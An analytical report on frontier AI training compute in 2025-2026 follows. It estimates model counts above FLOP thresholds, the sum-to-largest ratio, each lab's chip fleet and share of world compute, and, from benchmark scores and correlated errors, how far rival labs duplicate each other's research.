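Far fewer models have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP than in either central projection. Grok-3 passed the threshold in February 2025 and Grok 4 followed that summer. GPT-4.5 very likely passed it too, based on the hardware evidence. Claude Opus 4 is a speculative and doubtful fourth, because Anthropic's chief science officer has since put most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26. OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, may also have fallen short. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists it at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

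The largest known training run has also barely grown. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok-3. The median scenario required the largest run to grow 4.6-fold a year.

Part of this slowdown was probably real. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, so it would have had to use about half of them for three months. Labs had also found that they could improve an existing model by training it further in reasoning, at a small fraction of the cost of a bigger initial run. Josh You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

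Some outside observers think such runs have already happened. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and attributes it to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model from 2026. Another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that if developers train on about 120 tokens per active parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 1.2 trillion active parameters. Its author thinks the Mythos generation is the first plausibly large enough. The arithmetic is sound, but the model sizes are guesses based on the kind of server each model seems designed to run on.

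One or two runs at that scale would match Kumar and Manning's median of two by the end of 2026. They would do little to close the gap at 10^26, where the projections are correct only if there are at least 20 models whose training compute nobody has publicly estimated. Epoch AI's conservative figure of about ten now looks more accurate than its median of 30, but the labs haven't disclosed enough for a firmer conclusion. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI kept its estimate that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

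### Why the threshold has to move

Even a perfect count of models above 10^25 FLOP would be a poor measure of duplication, because it can only go up. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that a few models lead at any time, and that once one developer has trained at a given scale, others follow at an increasing rate. It counts 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP as of March 2024. By May 2025, Epoch AI's count was at least 324.

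That fourfold rise does not mean that rivalry at the frontier quadrupled, because the 10^23 FLOP threshold is far below the frontier. Grok-3 used 4,600 times that amount. If all 324 models had used exactly 10^23 FLOP, their combined compute would have been 7% of Grok-3's. The 10^25 threshold will also fall far below the frontier. By 2028 a run of that size may be routine for a university or a mid-sized company, and the count will mostly reflect how cheap such training has become.

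A better measure counts near-frontier models, those trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, so the threshold rises as the largest run grows. Kumar and Manning expect no growth in this count, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 and a 90% range of about 6 to 35. Epoch AI finds a historical median of three a year. It projects 11 for 2030 by extending a weak upward trend, and considers anything from three to 56 plausible.

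The two sets of numbers differ greatly even though they come from the same database. Most of the gap is probably due to the different periods they cover. Epoch AI's median goes back to 2010, when there were few notable models of any size. Kumar and Manning look at recent years and find 7 near-frontier models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI also counts a model and the versions later trained from it as one, which lowers its figures. The recent years are the better guide for a forecast about today's industry.

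The near-frontier count can fall suddenly when one developer pulls ahead. All 17 models on Epoch AI's list that came out in 2024 had at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run before them, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. xAI's Grok-3 then raised the one-tenth threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the seven models from early 2025 with estimates, only five met it, including Grok-3. The number of models above a fixed threshold kept rising throughout.

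### The sum-to-largest ratio

In a near-frontier count, a model with a tenth of the leader's compute counts the same as one with nine tenths. The sum-to-largest ratio avoids this by dividing the total training compute of all models in a period by that of the largest run. The ratio is five if five labs each train one model with the same amount of compute, and close to one if a single run uses far more than all the others combined. A forecaster who pooled every developer's final runs and treated the total as the largest run would overstate that run's compute by this ratio.

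Sorting the 25 models with estimates on Epoch AI's list by release date gives three very different ratios.

| Period | Models with estimates | Total compute (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B) | 8.4 |
| January to May 2025 | 7 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | 1.8 |

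The 2024 ratio depends on which year Gemini 1.0 Ultra is counted in, since Google announced it in December 2023 and opened it to the public two months later. Counting it in 2024 raises both the total and the largest run, and the ratio becomes 7.4. Counting it in 2023 but dividing the 2024 total by its compute, as the largest run to date, gives 6.4. GPT-4o's compute is also uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmarks. If the true figure were 2.2 times higher, the ratio would be 4.3.

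The ratio for early 2025 is low because Grok-3 alone used more compute than the 14 models from 2024 combined. It is probably a little too low. Five models from those months, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, have no compute estimate, and if each had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the ratio would be 2.3. Correcting GPT-4.5's compute estimate to fit the hardware evidence would by itself put the ratio between 1.9 and 2.6.

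The list also omits models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. This matters most in 2023, when few models had passed that level. Kumar and Manning, who include smaller models, put that year's total at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives a ratio of total compute to the largest run of 2.7. Their figures for the largest run's share imply ratios of 2.2 in 2020, when GPT-3 took 46% of the year's compute, and 6.7 in 2022. For 2024 they use a share of about 10%, which gives a ratio of about ten.

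The ratio has ranged from about two to about ten within five years, with no steady trend. It drops when one developer leaps ahead and rises as others catch up. It also depends on the period chosen. Treating the 17 months from January 2024 to May 2025 as one period gives a ratio of 2.5. A single year's ratio is therefore a bad basis for a long forecast.

Epoch AI projects a ratio of about five in its median scenario. The figure came from a check on electricity demand. Staff added up the compute of every model they had projected for 2030, calculated the number of chips required, and found that the power demand was implausibly high, so they cut their projected investment in the largest run from about $300 billion to $200 billion. A ratio of five is well within the historical range and closer to its middle than the ratios for 2024 and early 2025.

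The ratio and the near-frontier count are closely related. Under Kumar and Manning's rule with k = 1, compute is spread evenly across relative sizes, and a model of relative size x uses up x units of it. Adding up the models between a tenth of the largest run and the largest run itself gives

number of near-frontier models ≈ ln(10) × sum-to-largest ratio ≈ 2.3 × ratio.

The rule fits 2022 and 2024 well. It gives 15 models for 2022, compared with Kumar and Manning's count of 16, and 19 for 2024, compared with 17 on Epoch AI's list. It fits 2023 badly, giving 6 models compared with Kumar and Manning's count of 11.

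This relation explains the forecast of 14 to 16 near-frontier models. The midpoint of Kumar and Manning's range for the largest run's share, on their logarithmic scale, is about 16%. That is a ratio of 6.3, which gives 14.6 models, so the stable forecast mostly restates the assumed range. They based the range on past shares but weighted their draws towards its lower end because they expected more developers to reach the largest scale. Epoch AI's 11 models correspond to a ratio of 4.8, in line with the five it reports. The two teams therefore disagree about whether the future ratio will be about five or about six, a small difference compared with the swings of the past few years.

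### Hidden runs, shared bases and repeat developers

Every figure so far depends on what developers choose to reveal. Rahman and colleagues note that labs may train large models without announcing them, and that outsiders don't know how many. Models that labs abandon also leave no public trace. Kumar and Manning's assumed 40% covers only released models, so the other 60% includes unreleased models as well as experiments and inference.

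Many known models also lack compute figures. Epoch AI's database contains 70 notable base models from 2023, but only 44 have compute estimates. Regulation has not supplied the missing figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing compute rule includes an independent technical way to check that a developer has reported its training compute accurately or disclosed all the relevant runs.

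A hidden run larger than any known one would lower the ratio, as Grok-3 did, while several hidden runs of ordinary size would raise it. If the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is right and no rival came close, the ratio for 2026 could be near two. If two or three labs made similar runs, it could be four or more.

A count can also include the same training twice, because a developer may train one large base model and then produce several products from it with further training. Epoch AI's projections treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. Its list of 33 is meant to follow a similar rule but has separate entries for o1 and o3, which may share a base with other OpenAI models. Epoch AI's database includes a base model's compute in the total for each model built on it, so adding those totals would count the base run more than once. This largely does not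 affect the ratios above, because o1 and o3 have no compute estimates to add.

Finally, the count includes multiple runs by the same lab, which are not rivals of each other. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and many of those 19 are successive generations. OpenAI didn't duplicate GPT-4 by training GPT-4.5 two years later. A lab's video generator doesn't repeat the work of its chatbot either, though OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 may well duplicate each other's work.

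Keeping only each developer's largest model with a compute estimate removes most of this. For 2024, that leaves 11 models and lowers the ratio from 8.4 to 7.3, so most of that year's total came from different developers. But six of the 11 models came from outside the five leading American labs, including those from Saudi Aramco and Inflection AI, which used less than a third of the compute of the largest model. For the five labs alone, the 2024 ratio is 4.2.

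## From the world's chips to final training runs

The sum-to-largest ratio compares final training runs only with one another, so it is the same whether the runs occupy half the world's AI chips or a thousandth of them. Estimating how much compute the runs use means starting with all the world's AI chips, then narrowing to those that are running, those the leading labs use, those used for research, and finally those used to train released models. The evidence is fairly good for the number of chips but thin for the share used in final runs.

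### The world stock

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Nvidia's chips made up more than 13 million of these H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how analysts calculate such totals. They use earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate how many chips of each model Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered, then convert the counts into H100e.

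Some of these chips were not yet running. A chipmaker records revenue when it delivers the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, and a data centre then has to install it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year said it took place "within weeks". If chips typically start running three months after they are sold, those running in December 2025 were the ones sold by September, about 16 million H100e. If the delay is six months, the figure is about 12 million. The stock tripled in 2025, growing by roughly 32% every three months, so each three months of delay lowers the estimate by about a quarter.

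Applying one delay to every chip is a simplification. Overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025, which is a reason to lower the estimate of chips in service. But if some chips go into service immediately while others sit in storage for a year, those installed quickly make up a disproportionate share of a fast-growing fleet, and assuming a uniform delay makes the estimate too low. Epoch AI also points out that customers don't keep buying chips they can't install, so healthy sales suggest that no large backlog built up in the preceding months. The calculations below use 16 million unless otherwise stated.

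H100e ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ in how well they serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Owners and users

It is easier to find out who owns these chips than who uses them, and ownership differs greatly from use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A forecaster who counted the chips that labs or their parent companies own would credit Google DeepMind with more than twice the chips it can use, and OpenAI with almost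 none.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chip use of five labs. The estimates include chips that serve each lab's users but exclude those that a parent company rents to outsiders or uses for other business. The figures for the end of 2024 come from the accompanying documentation.

| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
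|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | | 38% |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have published its electrical capacity year by year. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power into H100e requires knowing which chips use it. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. After small corrections, Epoch AI's model gives OpenAI 1.95 gigawatts, enough for 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.36 million if every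 chip were a GB200. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e.

The main doubt is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover whole buildings, including cooling. If they do, the computing equipment draws less power than the figures suggest, by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. The analysts give this a 10% chance, partly because it would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100e.

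A lab's cloud bill provides a separate estimate:

H100e in use = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours).

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year, enough to pay for about 209,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour per H100e. The same method gives 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate based on power capacity. OpenAI's two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power capacity.

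The evidence from capacity and from spending conflicts for Anthropic in 2025. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet its cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. That could be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, and because about half of it probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, also support the larger figure, since they probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and the company rented Nvidia and Google chips as well. Epoch AI relies on the memo but allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

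The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab start from the number of chips their parent companies own. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which roughly 69% were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. The analysts guess that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, since businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, for a total of 46% of the chips in operation. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, about three quarters of them running, and also uses very large models to recommend posts and advertisements. The assumption that its AI lab gets about half is based on analysts' remarks on a podcast and estimates from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The true share could be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

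SpaceXAI is the simplest case because it mostly used its own two data centres, which held 554,000 H100e. The documentation puts the lab's total at 635,000 instead of 615,000 because a second batch of chips may have been partly running by December. The difference changes the five-lab total by a third of one percent.

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between about 5 and 7.5 million H100e, or 31% to 47% of the 16 million in operation. A longer installation delay would raise the labs' share by lowering the world total, but the increase would be limited because the delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab. With a delay of two quarters throughout, the five labs have about 5.6 million of 12 million H100e, or 47%.

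### Research and serving users

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users. It spent about $8 billion on research compute, which amounted to about 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of the year. In 2024, research had taken nearly three quarters of its compute.

The 2024 figure depends on an accounting assumption. Journalists who saw OpenAI's documents reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost the company was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on research and training together. If the company spread the cost over four years, that total would be $7 billion, or 80% of compute spending including inference, instead of 74%. The documents date from September 2024, so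 they include a projection for the last three months of the year.

Other labs' splits are less well known, but the evidence suggests that research takes a larger share of their compute than it does at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research in 2025, 60% of its compute bill, and research still took most of the bill in the first half of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 under a heading that mainly covers shared AI research. Much of that pays for staff and data, but the rest buys a lot of compute because Google gets its chips cheaply. Epoch AI thinks the figure is weak evidence that DeepMind's research uses about a million H100e, or 63% of the lab's total.

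If all five labs use half their compute for research, as OpenAI does, the total is 3.06 million H100e, or 19% of the world's operating compute. Using the separate figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, and assuming that Meta's lab and SpaceXAI use between half and four fifths of their compute for research, raises the total to 3.4 to 3.9 million, or 21% to 24%. The five labs together therefore probably use somewhat more than half their compute for research.

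Some research compute is used to run models rather than train them. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. A lab could therefore devote more of its chips to research while giving a smaller share of them to training runs.

### Final runs as a share of research

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), published their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the cost of the companies' final training runs, then compared the results with the OpenAI estimate.

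| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, they estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

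with the peak speed in FLOP per second. They matched each period's spending to models released about three months later, since a company pays for training before it publishes the result. Prices ranged from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation from 15% to 35%. Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its own attempts graded. The article gives 5% to 20% for this in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

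MiniMax's high share comes largely from its video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. That estimate is a little too low because the total still includes research for the video models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

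OpenAI's 9.6% depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Multiplying the low ends of the estimated ranges for its chips, training time and hourly price gives $130 million, and the high ends give nearly $1.2 billion. The geometric midpoint, about $390 million, is roughly four fifths of what OpenAI is thought to have spent on all its final runs in that period. In a year without such a run, the share would be far smaller. If GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it cost about $90 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, or little more than 1% of OpenAI's research compute for 2025. Even with several other models added, the share for that year may have been only a few percent.

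xAI probably devoted much more of its compute to final runs. At 40% utilisation, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4 would take about 350 million H100-hours. If the company's fleet grew steadily during 2025, that was about a tenth of all the chip time it had that year. If research took between half and four fifths of that time, this one model accounted for 13% to 22% of it. The figure is an upper estimate, because some of the training may have taken place before 2025. It suggests that the range from 10% to 23% is reasonable for a lab in a year when it trains a very large model.

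All these shares are of spending, not FLOP. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs' share rises from 9.6% of spending to about 18% of operations at OpenAI, and from 22.6% to 37% at MiniMax. Spending is the better measure of how the world's chips are used, since a lab pays for a rented chip by the hour whether it is busy or idle.

### Multiplying through

Putting the estimates together gives

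final runs' share of world compute = labs' share × research share × final-run share.

With the central figures, the product is 1.8% at the low end (38% × 50% × 9.6%) and 4.3% at the high end (38% × 50% × 22.6%).

| Use | Million H100e | Share of operating world compute |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in operation | 16 | 100% |
| Five labs, all uses | 6.1 | 38% |
| Five labs, research | 3.1 | 19% |
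| Five labs, final runs | 0.3–0.7 | 2–4% |
| of which the leader | 0.1–0.2 | 0.5–1.2% |
| of which the four rivals | 0.2–0.5 | 1.3–3.1% |

These numbers are illustrative. They are based on OpenAI's split between research and service, applied to all five labs, and on a final-run share drawn from three companies over slightly different periods. The last two rows also depend on the assumption that each lab's compute for final runs is proportional to its total compute, which puts OpenAI's share at 28%. That assumption was wrong for at least one lab in 2025, because xAI had the least compute of the five but performed the largest known run.

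The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Five labs | Their research | Their final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 38% | 19% | 1.8–4.3% |
| Installation takes two quarters | 47% | 23% | 2.3–5.3% |
| Labs have 5 million H100e in total | 31% | 16% | 1.5–3.5% |
| Labs have 7.5 million H100e in total | 47% | 23% | 2.3–5.3% |
| Research takes 74%, as at OpenAI in 2024 | 38% | 28% | 2.7–6.4% |
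| Final runs take 3% of research | 38% | 19% | 0.6% |

The two-quarter delay, the 74% research share and MiniMax's final-run share together imply that final runs use about 8% of the world's operating compute. The four rivals would account for less than 6%. It is hard to derive a much larger figure from the available evidence.

Estimates of training FLOP provide a check that doesn't rely on any lab's accounts. The number of AI chips in operation averaged about 10 million H100e during 2025. Those chips could perform about 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation. The largest known run, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 0.4% of that. If all the year's final runs together used two to five times as much as the largest, they used 0.8% to 2% of the capacity. This overlaps with only the bottom of the central case's range, which is to be expected if most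 labs had smaller final-run shares in 2025 than OpenAI had in 2024. A large unannounced run would raise the figure, but even a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would have used only about 1% of the year's capacity.

Repeated final runs use a small share of the world's operating compute. In the central case, they would duplicate at most about 3% of it, even if all four rivals trained exact copies of the leader's models. The rivals' other research takes 11% to 12%, between three and ten times as much. Any large duplication must therefore be in that other research, which counts of released models don't measure.

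At the end of 2025, the world's operating stock of chips was about nine times OpenAI's fleet, while the five labs together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Most of the gap between OpenAI's compute and the world's therefore came from dispersion outside the five labs rather than duplication among them.

### Developers outside the five

The calculation covers only five American developers, so it omits the Chinese labs, among others, whose models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much computing power individual Chinese labs use, mainly because its researchers know the American industry better. It does estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, or about a million H100e, and that their share had been falling.

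That total omits chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist, who estimate, with great uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illicitly in 2024. That many chips would add at most a tenth to the Chinese total. The amount of rented compute is harder to bound. Hardware quality also matters, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, and its chips may be slower in practice than their rated speeds.

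If Chinese companies used all one million of their H100e as the five American labs are assumed to use theirs, final runs would take 50,000 to 110,000 H100e, adding less than one percentage point to the share of the world's compute that goes to final runs. The addition is probably smaller, because much of the Chinese stock runs recommendation systems and other services.

Individual Chinese labs may have far less compute than OpenAI, judging by the two that publish accounts. At $2 an hour for each H100e, Z.ai's annual research spending would keep about 12,000 H100e running, and MiniMax's about 8,000. OpenAI was using about 900,000 for research by the end of 2025. Larger Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba certainly have more than Z.ai and MiniMax, but they don't publish comparable figures. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is also much smaller than SpaceX's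 Colossus 2, with about 7% of its computing capacity, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### A rising share

The five leading labs' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world stock tripled. Their share of the compute from all chips sold, a measure that avoids the question of installation delays, rose from about 22% at the end of 2024 to 31% a year later. The 22% figure is close to the 23% that AI 2027's forecast gave for six developers, but it is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's compute that the analysts call "a fairly unprincipled guess".

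OpenAI's share of the five-lab total rose only from 26% to 28%. The labs' gains therefore came mostly from growing faster as a group than the rest of the world, and little from OpenAI growing faster than the other four. If this growth continued, repeated research would take up a larger share of world compute, unless the labs used the new chips mainly to serve customers.

In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third annually, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. At the same rates, the five labs, starting from 38%, would have all of the world's AI compute in less than three and a half years. Since that is impossible, either their growth must slow or chip production must speed up before then.

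Only partial figures are available for 2026, not comparable estimates of all five labs' fleets. Epoch AI reports that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If annual sales grew 2.5-fold from 2025's figure of about 13 million H100e, the total sold would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. If its fleet quadruples, as it roughly did in each of the two previous years, OpenAI will have about 7 million H100e, or 13% of all the computing power sold, up from 9%.

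Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give more detail about its compute spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Downing gives a figure of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. In the third quarter, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. About half of that went to short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

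Spending therefore roughly tripled between the first and third quarters, but the number of chips probably rose by less, because short-term compute is expensive. Anthropic's first-quarter bill and its fleet at the end of 2025 imply a price of about $1.25 per H100e-hour. At that price the third-quarter bill would pay for 3.7 million H100e, and at $2 it would pay for 2.3 million. That range is about two to three times the company's fleet at the start of the year.

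Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If this continues, the largest lab could lose ground to its closest rival while both take a larger share of the world's chips. SpaceXAI's position is less clear. By mid-2026 its parent had about 1.4 million H100e but was renting some of them to competitors, leaving perhaps 1.1 million for its own lab.

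No publicly known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's, so final runs appear not to have grown as fast as these fleets. Unless labs have made much larger runs without announcing them, final training now takes a smaller share of their compute than it did in 2024, and experiments, data generation and serving users take more.

How long the labs' share can keep rising depends on contracts and money. Cloud companies have already committed much of their capacity to other customers for years, so a lab that wants it must wait or pay a premium. Anthropic has signed commitments that run for up to 20 years, some starting in 2028 or later. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require industry investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double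 every year.

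## What parallel runs repeat and what they add

At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs were using roughly a fifth of the world's operating AI compute for research. Some of that research repeated what a rival had already done. Compute counts as redundant here if a single organisation that could see all five labs' results could have reached the same knowledge and equally good models without it. Similar benchmark scores are the most visible sign of redundancy but weak evidence for it.

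### How close the leading models are

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines a set of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six labs had a model scoring above 50 in July 2026, up from two in early June. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 57. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs had been at the frontier.

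The leading labs' scores soon spread out again. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, but Google's best model only 50. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had grown from 3 points to 12. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, according to a company slide that the blogger Simon Willison described.

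Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. By September, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, which lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 60 to 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 59 to 47, widening the gap between them from one point to three. The October version gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. This may be one reason the open-weight models fell back.

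Score gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), another composite of many benchmarks, can be roughly converted into months. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table applies that rate to recent models from eight developers, using scores Epoch AI had published by mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Model | ECI score | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
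|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | less than 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were level, while Google and Meta trailed by about half a year. The scores are uncertain, and the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (153 to 163) overlap. Converting points into months is also imprecise. In 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average, which would be seven months at the usual rate, but Epoch AI measures their actual lag at four months.

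Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

Human voters see even less difference between the models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on a leaderboard where people compare two answers and choose the better one (Stanford HAI, 2026). The leaderboard uses a chess-style rating scale, on which a 22-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

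None of this shows that the labs did the same work. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly identical ECI scores, 147.1 and 146.6, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as much. Even if the figure for Grok 4 is 31 times too high, the margin Epoch AI allows for speculative estimates, Grok 4 still took almost four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, so the two developers are very unlikely to have used the same training recipe.

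An overall score also hides differences in what models are good at. In July, Kimi K3 was two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index but ahead on a test of long office tasks. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering.

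### Whether they make the same mistakes

If rival models were near copies, they would get the same questions wrong in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this in two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and the other from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

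When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement on Helm by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there, with predicted agreement rising from 60% to nearly 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 7 points and high accuracy added 5.

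Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

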